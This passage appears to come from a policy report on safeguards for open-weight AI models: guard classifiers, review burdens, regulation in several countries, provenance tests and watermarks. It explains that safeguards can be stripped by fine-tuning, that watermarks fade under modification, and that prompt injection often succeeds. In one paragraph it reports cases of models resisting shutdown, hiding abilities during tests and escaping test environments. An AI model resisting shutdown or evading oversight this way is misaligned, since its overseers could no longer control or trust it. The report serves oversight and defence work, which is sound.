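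On the regulatory test, however, Qwen3Guard found only 4% of the harmful requests in context, probably because the two tests use different definitions of harm. The regulations include duties on the people who develop and deploy AI, which a general list of harms may not cover. Zhao and colleagues also gave gpt-oss-safeguard the relevant rule along with each item, which is more help than it would get from a deployer with a long policy. They had a stake in the results too, since they had built a competing guard, which came out ahead. The results show that a firm subject to such rules can't assume that a general guard will enforce them, though they don't show that Qwen3Guard misses 96% of fraud.

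The 27% false-alarm rate for gpt-oss-safeguard also needs careful interpretation, because the harmless plain requests were close copies of the harmful ones with the intent reversed. This made them much harder to distinguish from harmful requests than ordinary traffic would be.

Another test suggests that access to the rule matters more than specialised training. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) gave guards conversations to judge against short written policies. In English, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B scored 97 and Qwen3Guard scored 64, while an ordinary Qwen model the same size as Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) scored 98. Other models wrote the test conversations to follow or break the policies, so the violations may have been easy to spot for any model that could apply the policy. Even so, a small firm that can write down its rules may be able to use a general model as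 its guard.

### Other languages

Abdullahi and colleagues mainly wanted to test guards in African languages. They based their policies and conversations on questions from 155 health workers, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six countries. They used Google Translate to translate the material into ten languages and discarded translations that scored badly on an automatic quality check.

When both the conversation and the policy were in an African language, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B's score fell from 97 to 78, and Qwen3Guard's fell from 64 to 42. When the conversation was in an African language but the policy was in English, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B scored 85 instead of 78, and the larger 120-billion-parameter version scored 81 instead of 52. A developer in Kampala using one of these guards should therefore try keeping the policy in English, even if every user writes in Luganda. The developer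 would have to test both policy languages, though, because DynaGuard, another guard that reads policies, did better with the translated policy.

The differences between widely spoken languages are smaller and less consistent. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which presents a rival guard from Alibaba, gpt-oss-safeguard scored between 80 and 86 in ten major languages and did worst in Chinese. But Wu and colleagues found that it did better in Chinese than in English, as did nearly all the other guards. Llama Guard 4 varies more by language. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), also from the developers of a competing product, reports that it scored 66 for judging answers in English and 47 in Arabic, while Qwen3Guard's scores barely differed.

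Guards can also err in different directions outside English. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guards that check what AI agents do. In other languages, open models with 17 to 30 billion parameters tended to block too much, while the guards that blocked too little all had fewer than 10 billion. Testing only in English revealed neither problem. A deployer that sets its threshold on English examples could therefore refuse ordinary requests from Turkish speakers, or miss dangerous ones, without its tests showing a problem.

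### Specialist fields

Technical vocabulary causes a similar problem. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value a lender assumes for an asset. A guard that recognizes only the ordinary meaning will not flag a request to conceal one. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of mostly older guards on 2,275 such items from finance, medicine and law. Llama Guard 3 scored 74 on financial prompts, 69 on medical and 68 on legal. OpenAI's general moderation service scored less than 1 overall.

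A guard that the researchers trained on material from these fields scored above 90 on prompts in all three. Medicine was still the hardest, with a score of 86 on answers. The results probably favour the new guard, because the same team made its training data and the test by similar methods. Only the financial labels were checked by specialists, who were among the paper's authors.

Newer general guards aren't necessarily better in specialized fields. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports an average score of 58 for Llama Guard 4, slightly below Llama Guard 2's 62, in a test based on rules for the American finance industry. A bank would have to test a guard on the kinds of questions the bank expects and perhaps fine-tune it.

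Robots are harder still to safeguard, because whether an instruction is harmful can depend on the robot's surroundings. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested the larger gpt-oss-safeguard on instructions to a robot. In one, the speaker mentions that a cat sits on the stove every evening and that the heat will burn her paws, then asks the robot to turn the stove on. The guard flagged none of the 51 instructions of this kind in any of three runs. Its policies were modelled on those of other general guards, and its threshold required near certainty before it flagged anything, so a policy written for household robots might do better. A sensor that keeps the stove off while something is sitting on it would be more dependable, since it doesn't have to interpret the instruction.

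### How far to trust the scores

Some guards may have seen the test questions in training. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a widely used detector of attacks on models got a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 examples it had not seen. The second test may also have contained a kind of attack the detector was not built to find, but the drop is still worrying. Wu and colleagues took their harmful prompts from a public collection that was also used to train Octopus, one of the 18 guards.

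The labels are also imperfect. Wu and colleagues had three models vote on what was harmful and used human reviewers only in some cases. Zhao and colleagues kept an item only if at least four of five models agreed, and found that human annotators agreed with the labels about 82% of the time. So some of a guard's apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements with the labels. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which compared AI judges with human annotators, concludes that people are still needed for subtle harms.

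A deployer should use published scores to choose two or three guards to try. It can then label a few thousand of its own requests and measure how many harmful ones each guard misses and how many harmless ones it blocks.

### A million requests a day

Even a very accurate guard produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its guard detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day the guard

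- catches 95 harmful requests,
- misses 5,
- wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests.

The chance that a flagged request is really harmful is therefore 95 / (95 + 9,999), or about 0.9%. In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

When p is tiny, the result depends much more on the false-alarm rate f than on the detection rate d. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would catch five more harmful requests but leave all 9,999 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 of them.

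If the company had a person check every flag, at two minutes each, the 10,094 flags would take about 336 hours, or a day's work for 42 people. Reviewers would see about 105 false alarms for every real case, and after a few hours many would start dismissing flags too quickly. The guards' explanations may not save them much time. Wu and colleagues tested three guards that explain their verdicts and found that even the best did badly at pointing to the passage that justified each verdict, though the measure may be harsh on explanations in the guard's own words.

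The company could instead block every flagged request automatically, but it would then refuse 9,999 harmless requests a day. That might be tolerable for a homework helper. It would be much worse for a health service if some of those requests came from patients asking what to do about an overdose.

Real guards may do worse than the one in this example. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the guard with the best balance on prompts, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of harmless ones. At those rates, the service would catch about 90 harmful requests a day and wrongly flag about 91,000. The guard's false-alarm rate on real traffic could be quite different, which is another reason for the company to measure it.

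The difficulty arises because harm is rare, so it is less severe where harm is common. In the study of messages from Medicaid patients, 8.2% were hazards. A guard with 95% detection and 1% false alarms would flag about 87 of every 1,000 such messages, of which about 78 would be real hazards. A nurse could easily check that many, but none of the triage tools in that study came close to those detection and false-alarm rates.

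### Making review manageable

A second guard could shorten the queue by checking everything the first one flags. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 90 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones remain, so nearly half of the remaining flags are correct. About five more harmful requests would be missed. But the two guards' mistakes won't be fully independent, especially if both come from the same base model or were trained on similar data.

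Counting flags by account may be more useful. Suppose 50,000 people send 20 requests each, and ten of them send all 100 harmful requests, ten apiece. If false alarms fall at random, an honest user has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting three or more flags in a day. Reviewing only accounts with at least three flags would give the company about 60 accounts to check, including all ten senders of harmful requests. In practice, false alarms are not random. A toxicologist might trigger them every day, and someone who sends a single harmful request would escape review. Still, a small team could realistically check 60 accounts but not 10,000 messages.

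The company can also choose what people review based on the action the system is about to take. If only 300 of the million requests lead to a refund or a deleted file, someone can review those 300 actions before they happen, whether or not a guard has flagged them. The number of reviews then depends on the system's permissions. This doesn't help when the answer itself is harmful, as with instructions for a weapon, because the system takes no further action for a person to review.

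### When the deployer does not want them

Everything so far assumes that the person running the model wants the safeguards to work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that safeguards released alongside an open-weight model "can be trivially disabled".

A scammer with a private copy of a model has no reason to run a fraud guard, so it makes no difference whether the best one available detects 60% of fraud or 99%. The scammer may still want some safeguards, such as a sandbox that stops an agent from deleting the scammer's own files, but those don't protect the victims.

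Added safeguards are most useful against accidents, because nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards. They also reduce casual misuse, since a customer who asks a chatbot for something harmful may give up after one refusal. Some people who download a model will also leave its filter on, because they don't know how to remove it or don't care enough to try. The UK AI Security Institute therefore still sees a use for releasing safeguards with open weights, both to stop unsophisticated users and to give downstream developers safeguards they can build into their products.

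Attacks by outsiders on an honest deployer's system are a harder case. Someone might send the hospital a message with hidden instructions for its model, a technique called prompt injection. Developers report that such attacks succeed less often than they used to, but the update to the *International AI Safety Report* notes that attackers with ten attempts still succeed about half the time. A guard adds another layer of defense, though attacks designed for each layer can defeat several together. Permissions matter most here because they limit the damage when an attack succeeds. If the hospital's system has no way to send email, an attacker who takes control of the model could still scramble the inbox but could not use the model to email patients' records to a stranger.

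These safeguards do not prevent misuse by someone with a private copy of the model, or by a business whose product is harmful. A company that sells fake sexual images of real people can keep excellent logs and choose permissions carefully, and use both to run its business more smoothly.

Honest deployers also differ in how much they want safeguards. A service that refuses 9,999 harmless requests a day will hear more from the customers it refuses than from the victims of the harmful requests it misses. This gives it a commercial reason to raise the threshold at which the guard refuses requests until the complaints stop, and it could still truthfully say that it has a guard.

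## Whether law and sector regulators reach the deployers

A regulator could stop a service from weakening its guard to reduce complaints, for example by setting a minimum detection rate and inspecting the service's test results. It would need legal authority over the service and enough skilled staff to check the tests. Governments have written most of their AI-specific rules for developers of the largest models or, in China, for companies that offer generative AI to the public. A hospital or bank that adapts an open-weight model for its own use often falls outside both groups and answers mainly to its industry's regulators.

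### China's rules for public services

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued the country's main binding rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures, in July 2023. The Measures apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China, whether that provider trained the model or downloaded it. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, adjust the model to prevent a repeat, and report it to the authorities.

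A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment and a filing with CAC. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, described the tests in a February 2024 document that a national standard has since replaced. The provider had to sample at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

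Under rules like these, a company that fine-tunes Qwen for a public chatbot has to test its own version, including the refusals that fine-tuning may have weakened. Few people who publish derivatives describe testing them this way. But the Chinese tests mostly cover content that the state bans, so passing them is weak evidence that a model won't help with hacking.

The Measures also exclude many deployers, including companies, universities and other organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A hospital that uses generative AI to sort its own inbox does not have to file, though it might if it gave patients a chatbot. Most of the factory agents that AI Plus calls for would be exempt. The Measures do not clearly cover a developer that only publishes weights, although the large Chinese developers also run public apps and have to file for those.

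By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, and another 105 products that relied on someone else's already filed model had completed a lighter registration with local officials. In June 2025, CAC reported that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 products. The campaign's targets included public services that had skipped filing or registration. Chinese officials do act against deployers, but often after launch and mainly over content. In June 2024, for instance, officials in Chongqing suspended an AI writing site's text generation for 15 days because it had produced banned material.

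Chinese courts can also hold deployers responsible. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that the Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so a victim has to show fault by the provider as well as harm. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider owe compared with its users.

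Fault can be hard to establish. In a case reported in January 2026, a chatbot's answers to a user included false information about a university and a promise of 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's claim because the provider had taken reasonable precautions. In an earlier Hangzhou case, a user of an image-generation platform had trained an add-on to draw the superhero Ultraman and shared it there. The platform was the company that the rights holder could find and sue, and the courts ordered it to pay 30,000 yuan for contributing to copyright infringement.

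### What Framework 3.0 adds

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers more of the people who handle a model. TC260 released it on 14 September after drafting it with research institutes and companies under CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The Framework isn't binding, but in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng describes it as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee companies. Its influence may therefore exceed its legal force, particularly since Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body.

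TC260 writes that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can update or repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models, because the vendor alone designs their safeguards. Outsiders can't easily audit those safeguards, users can't adjust them, and the safeguards may be poorly suited to a particular setting. On this view, a country that adopts open models trades one set of weaknesses for another.

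The Framework has separate guidance for model developers, those who build and deploy applications, those who operate them, and users. The 2023 Measures group the middle two as "providers". Separating them makes sense for a hospital, because the firm that installs a triage system may no longer be involved when the hospital's patients or staff change. TC260 also wants to grade risks by a system's setting, capability and scale of use. The same model could then need much stronger precautions in a hospital than in a homework helper.

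TC260's Framework gives agents their own risk category and a separate appendix on managing them. It lists the misuse of identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. A deployer has a good deal of control over permissions, tools and memory, but much less over how the model plans. The Framework also describes models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities during tests, or escaped from a test into real systems. A hospital can limit what such a model can access, but it would need the developer's help to find out why the model behaved that way.

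In an interview that 华侨网 republished as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer said that the Framework's guidance on open models prohibits some ways of downloading and using them. The Framework is not binding, so these prohibitions have legal effect only if a regulator or court adopts them.

Practice is some way behind the text. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at CAC's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data and for backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of guardrails. A hospital is unlikely to find the first two by itself. Wang's centre helped to draft the Framework, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Another official told CNR that the plan is to combine companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

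### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as Qwen, and for the systems that firms build with them. A model's provider has to document it, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who fine-tunes the model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

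Hardly any integrator will come close. Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens, and a hospital fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of patients' messages. Training computation is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

so the original run took about 1.7 × 10^24 operations and the hospital's about 4.8 × 10^18. The hospital would have to train on 12 trillion tokens, or 120,000 times as many, to reach a third. If the hospital didn't know the original figure, the guidelines would let it use a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, which is still nearly 7,000 times its total. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, report that the EU's AI Office expects very few modifiers to be in scope. Those few have to document only their own changes, unless the model is in the Act's highest risk class.

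The threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's safety. Guo and colleagues destroyed most of a model's refusals with 100 harmless examples. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on filtered data, and even the heaviest attack on those models used about 0.05% as much text as the original training. Capability can also change with little computation. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most post-training improvements helped at least as much as a fivefold increase in training computation. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training.

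Developers of open models have lighter duties. If the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the weights and basic technical information are public, the developer needn't prepare the documentation for regulators or for firms that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict use by scale, so Z.ai's special condition for very large companies might disqualify GLM-5.3.

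The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model has to evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it from theft, even if the weights are public. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) applied the safety commitments in the Act's accompanying voluntary code only to models with systemic risk, and the final code kept that limit. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must write a safety framework before release and keep monitoring the model afterwards. A developer that publishes weights is much better able to write the framework than to monitor the model. No large Chinese developer was among the code's first signatories in August 2025, though the Act applies to them whether or not they sign.

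The code's copyright chapter also covers open models below the systemic-risk line. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, signatories must take proportionate technical steps to stop their models from reproducing protected training content. They must also give copyright holders a contact point for complaints and handle those complaints fairly, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Open-source developers have lighter obligations only for infringement by users. The draft exempted these developers from prohibiting infringement in a use policy, while the final version requires them to tell users in the model's documentation that infringing uses are prohibited. A notice is suitable for developers that can't control copies of their models, but it doesn't ensure that users read it.

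### Duties for high-risk systems

The Act applies to integrators through its rules for high-risk systems, which include tools that assess creditworthiness or triage emergency patients. A system that sorts patients' messages might count as emergency triage or as a medical device, depending on what the hospital uses it for.

| What a firm does with a downloaded model | Its position under the EU Act |
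|---|---|
| Fine-tunes it with no more than a third of the original computing | No new duties as a model provider |
| Fine-tunes it with more than that | Provider of the modified model, generally with duties limited to the change |
| Builds it into a high-risk system, to sell or for its own use | Provider of the system, with duties to manage risks, test, document and enable logging |
| Uses a high-risk system that another firm built | Deployer, with duties to follow instructions, arrange human oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs |

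A hospital that adapts a small open model for emergency triage could therefore have no duties for the model but extensive duties for the system. These duties largely match what the hospital controls, since it chose the system's purpose and permissions. But the hospital has to document the whole system, and the model at its core may come with very little documentation because the Act exempts the model's developer from supplying it. A developer outside the EU that qualifies for the exemption doesn't even have to appoint a European representative for officials to contact.

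Most of these duties haven't begun. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as credit scoring and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to December 2027 and August 2028. National authorities will handle most enforcement of the system rules, and many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming theirs. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the models, had about 125 staff in 2025.

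### India and the United States

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published AI governance guidelines in November 2025 that recommend against a separate AI law for now. The guidelines rely on existing laws and on regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India, with a new group to coordinate them and an AI Safety Institute to provide technical advice. They suggest grading a firm's liability by its role, the risk and the care it took. They also propose clarifying how the Information Technology Act of 2000 applies to AI developers and deployers, since its categories suit websites and telecoms companies better.

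The approach depends on how well existing laws work. Most of the duties in India's data protection law, for example, were not due to take effect until May 2027. The government is already spending heavily to promote AI. Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026) lists tax holidays of more than 20 years for data centres and subsidised computing for priority sectors. An Indian clinic could get help running a model long before it gets clear instructions on how to test one.

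The three main AI bills before the US Congress, which Transformer compared in December 2026, concentrate on frontier developers. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. California's law of September 2025 also covers frontier developers, and its requirements include transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers (A&O Shearman, *California adopts landmark AI law*). Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 with duties for deployers, but postponed it in 2025 before it took effect. An American clinic or bank therefore deals mostly with rules written for medicine or finance.

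### A hospital's regulators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Some software that advises doctors doesn't count if they can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. Those reasons are hard to review when a model has ranked a list of 30 messages by comparing them in pairs. The FDA has also seldom policed hospitals' own software, so a company that sells a triage tool will usually face closer scrutiny than a hospital that builds one.

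If the company builds its tool on an adapted Qwen model and the FDA treats the tool as a device, the FDA can ask what it is for, which patients the company tested it on, and how often it missed urgent cases. For a device that connects to the internet, the company also has to list its software components, including open-source ones, and have a plan for fixing security flaws. These duties cover much of the work that can lapse when a developer publishes a fix and leaves others to install it.

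The FDA also recognises IEC 62304, an international standard for medical software, which has a category for software "of unknown provenance", such as a downloaded component without full records of how it was developed. The company using the component has to specify what it needs the component to do and check the published list of known faults. This works well for a database program with a public list of bugs, but a model card that only says the model "may generate harmful content" gives the company very little to check.

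The FDA has the same difficulty. It can require tests on rural patients, but it can't establish whether medical exam questions leaked into Qwen's training data or whether somebody planted a hidden trigger. The company doesn't know, and Alibaba, which trained Qwen, isn't the maker of the medical device. The FDA can still refuse to authorise the tool if the company's evidence isn't good enough. Refusal would protect patients from that tool, but it wouldn't stop a hospital from downloading the same model and building its own.

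Other rules apply to the hospital directly. A 2024 US anti-discrimination rule required hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts, from May 2025, to identify decision tools that use traits such as race or sex and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A hospital could do this by changing a patient's demographic details and checking whether the ranking changes. China's 2022 rules for online medical care forbid using AI to replace a doctor or to generate prescriptions automatically, whichever model a hospital uses.

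Enforcement cases tend to concern claims that officials can check. In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI summaries of patients' records to hospitals and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, and the company agreed to explain its measurements and warn customers about risks. Ordinary consumer law was enough to reach an integrator, but it helped that Pieces had published a figure. Officials would have much less to investigate at a hospital that never measures its errors.

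Staffing may limit oversight as much as the law does. In 2025 the US health department announced cuts of about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, but said it would spare device reviewers. Those reviewers assess products before sale, whereas finding a tool that has deteriorated after sale depends on inspections and on reports from hospitals, which may not have noticed the problem.

### A bank's regulators

Banks have a longer history of testing models than hospitals do. In 2011, the Federal Reserve told American banks to have their models checked by people who hadn't built them. A bank that bought a model was supposed to ask the vendor for evidence of how the model had been developed and tested. If the vendor kept details secret, the bank had to rely more on its own tests and on comparing the model's predictions with what actually happened.

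Some of this is easier with an open-weight model. A bank that downloads Qwen can run as many tests as it likes on a copy that never changes, whereas the provider of a served model may update it without warning. The bank can also keep the exact version it used to refuse a customer's loan, in case a regulator asks about the decision a year later. It still can't see the training data, and with a free download it has no vendor that has promised to answer its questions.

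Lenders in the United States must also give specific reasons when they refuse credit. If a bank uses a language model such as Qwen to assess applications, it can't just pass on the model's explanation, because that may not describe what affected the decision. The bank could instead use the model only to extract figures from documents, and use a simpler formula to calculate the credit score. An examiner could check that formula without knowing anything about the model.

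In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. The attorney general alleged that Earnest hadn't tested its automated lending models for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants, and had given some people inaccurate reasons for refusing them. Earnest was responsible for testing because it made the loans. The case didn't involve an open-weight language model, but the same reasoning would apply to a lender that used one.

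Regulators have much less power over the developer. In the EU, financial firms must keep a register of their contracts for computing services, and supervisors can directly oversee the most important suppliers. In November 2025 they named 19 such suppliers, including the large American cloud companies. If a bank rents Qwen from one of these companies, the service will appear in the bank's register. If the bank downloads Qwen for free and runs it on its own machines, there may be no contract to record. A supervisor could then miss that 50 banks depend on the same base model, even if each bank has tested its own copy properly.

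Regulators also supervise some lenders more closely than others. The largest American banks have federal examiners assigned to them full-time, but a small online lender doesn't. In April 2025, the leaders of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 staff, and the courts intervened. A Reserve Bank of India committee published a survey in 2025 of 612 regulated institutions, of which about a fifth were using or developing AI. Only 18% of that group reported keeping audit logs. A licence gives a regulator power over a lender, but it doesn't ensure that the lender keeps the records an examiner would need.

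### Whether to regulate people who modify models

Most firms have no regulator like the FDA or the RBI. *Beyond the Binary* argues that existing regulation can't contain the systemic risks of released models. Williams and colleagues consider whether governments should therefore regulate "downstream developers", anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies someone else's model.

The strongest reason to directly regulate companies that modify models is that rules for the original developer may otherwise achieve little. A government could require a developer to train refusals into its model, but have no power over a company that removes them. Direct rules would give the regulator that power, and honest firms would know what they have to do. Even a simple register would help officials find out who modifies models and why.

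The main difficulty is the number of deployers. Williams and colleagues note that organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which permits modifications, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. A regulator that had to oversee them all would have few staff for each. Small firms might leave the market, or ignore the rules because they didn't expect anyone to check. Many also know too little about the original model to judge how a change affects it. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of a modification causing harm, although such a link is hard to prove.

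A government could put the duty on the original developer instead. The developer would have to consider likely modifications when it assessed its model, and could screen customers or restrict fine-tuning through its API. This would keep the number of regulated companies small, but Williams and colleagues accept that many of the measures would be impractical for open models. A developer can't screen people who download its model from a public website. The developer might also respond to the duty by banning all modifications, which would defeat much of the purpose of a diffusion-first strategy.

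The lightest option is to rely on voluntary guidance and on courts. Courts can work well when the harm is easy to trace. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The passenger had a screenshot as proof. If a model ranked a patient's message too low, the patient would have no such evidence. Court cases also come after the harm, so they work much better for disputes over airline fares than for harms as severe as the release of an engineered virus.

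Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and with rules for original developers, while governments watch for harm from modified models. If that proved insufficient, they would regulate modifiers of a regulated model, but only those who had knowingly and significantly altered the model's safeguards or had another reason to believe the change could create unacceptable risk. These modifiers would then register with the authorities and show either that the risk was acceptable or that they had reduced it.

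This is a better test than the EU's threshold because it depends on what the modification does, not on how much computing it takes. It would cover someone who removes a powerful model's refusals in an afternoon. But a firm that never tests its fine-tuned model won't know that it has weakened the safeguards, so the word "knowingly" could give firms a reason not to test. The second condition helps, especially if the original developer has warned that fine-tuning weakens refusals. A duty to test the model on the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning would help more, and it would cost much less than a full safety assessment.

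None of this would make a criminal register a private copy. Direct rules could still reach people who strip safeguards and publish the result, if officials can identify them. Williams and colleagues leave to later research whether hosts should have duties too. The case for such duties is fairly good, since a regulator could deal with a few large hosts more easily than with thousands of uploaders. The Ultraman case also shows that a court can hold a platform responsible for what its users train and share. Uploaders could move their files to a host in another country, but fewer people would come across them there.

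## What can be monitored after the weights are public

Regulators can act against a host, an integrator or an uploader only after someone notices a problem. Once the weights are public, several parties each see part of what happens, but only the people running private copies see how those copies are used.

| Party | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Download counts, published derivatives, public complaints, traffic on its own API | What people do with downloaded copies |
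| Host that distributes files | Uploads, downloads and account details | Everything after the download |
| Host that runs the model | Its customers' requests and the model's answers | What customers do with the answers, and anyone using another host |
| Integrator | Its own logs, its users' complaints and sometimes the outcome | The same fault at other firms |
| Regulator | Filings, incident reports and whatever its inspectors find | Deployments that nobody has reported |

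Developers can recover a little of the monitoring they lose when they release weights. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of similar models that companies serve through APIs, checking publicly hosted derivatives, and sharing warnings with others. If Z.ai saw its API customers trying a new kind of fraud with GLM-5.3, it could guess that people with downloaded copies were trying it too. But API traffic is a biased sample, because the people most worried about being caught have the most reason to use a private copy. The EU's code of practice also accepts that misuse is hard to monitor after an open release. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users.

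### Obstacles that open weights make worse, and one they ease

Much of the difficulty of monitoring AI systems is the same whether or not their weights are public. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 papers and collected the views of more than 250 participants in three workshops held by CAISI. Participants complained of high costs, a shortage of qualified staff and a lack of agreed standards for what to measure. They also lacked reliable correct answers to compare a system's outputs with, and disagreed about who should do the monitoring. The paper records what experts find hard and does not measure how well their monitoring works.

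Some of these obstacles are worse for open-weight models, which one participant called "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A developer usually learns how people use its model only if deployers tell it, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know who the deployers are. This also makes a use policy harder to enforce. One participant warned that people can fine-tune models to generate child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations don't monitor for this.

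Anyone with a model's weights can inspect its internal workings, which the literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed increasingly holds is necessary for rigorous evaluation. A hospital, for example, can inspect its own copy and keep the logs on its own machines. Open weights can therefore make it easier for a willing integrator to monitor its own system, but harder for the developer and the regulator to monitor the systems that others run.

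### Tracing a product to its base model

If Alibaba found a serious fault in a version of Qwen, somebody would need to work out which products used that version. The companies selling those products may not disclose which model they used. According to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, the coding company Cursor released a feature in March 2026 that used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without crediting it. Days later, the Japanese company Rakuten launched a model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the original licence file.

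Provenance tests try to establish a model's origin from its behaviour. The tester builds a "fingerprint", a pattern in how the base model responds to chosen prompts, and checks whether the suspect product has the same pattern. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) treats a model as derived if someone made it by training the base model further or compressing it. The tester needs full access to the base model but can query the suspect product through an ordinary API.

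*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of a developer's training data to test whether a suspect model came from that developer's model. Developers usually shuffle their training examples, and a model tends to memorize the later ones better. If the suspect model's memorization matches the order in which the developer used the examples, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. The developer doesn't have to plant anything in the model beforehand, but the test requires a record of the training order, so a regulator couldn't run it without the developer's help.

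A merged model combines the weights of two or more others, so it can have several sources. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore presents a method that lists a model's likely sources. In the paper's experiments, the lists were short and included all the true sources at the rate the method guarantees.

These tests work best when nobody is trying to defeat them. *Stemma* (2026), which needs only the suspect model's written answers, assumes that nobody has changed the model or its interface to recognise the test questions or alter the replies. A company hiding a model's origin could do either. Testers can't query a private copy. A clear match shows only that a product was built on the faulty model. The integrator may have corrected the fault during fine-tuning, so somebody still has to test the product for it.

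### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output that a detector can find but a reader can't. In one common method, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the software that picks each token slightly favours the green ones. A text with far more green tokens than chance would produce probably came from that model.

The provider of a served model can watermark its output because the provider controls the software that picks the tokens. Someone who downloads the weights can use different software that doesn't add the watermark. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to train the watermark into the weights, usually by having the model imitate a watermarked copy of itself.

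Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested whether such watermarks survive ordinary modifications. They watermarked Llama-2-7B, modified it, and had it write 100 passages of 200 tokens. They set the detector to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked text. For the trained-in green-token watermark, the detection rates were:

- 99% for the unmodified model
- 98% to 99% after compression to about a quarter of the usual precision
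- 50% after an equal merge with the original, unmarked model
- 35% after 500 steps of fine-tuning on general web text, and 22% after 2,500 steps.

None of the five kinds of watermark they tested withstood full fine-tuning on web text.

When watermarked text is rare, a 22% detection rate also means that few of the detector's flags are correct. Suppose a website checks 10,000 passages, of which 100 come from the watermarked model. With the unmodified model, the detector finds 99 of them and wrongly flags 495 others, so about 17% of its flags are correct. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning, it finds 22 and still wrongly flags 495, so only about 4% are correct. Longer passages are easier to detect, but many spam messages and fake reviews are shorter than 200 tokens.

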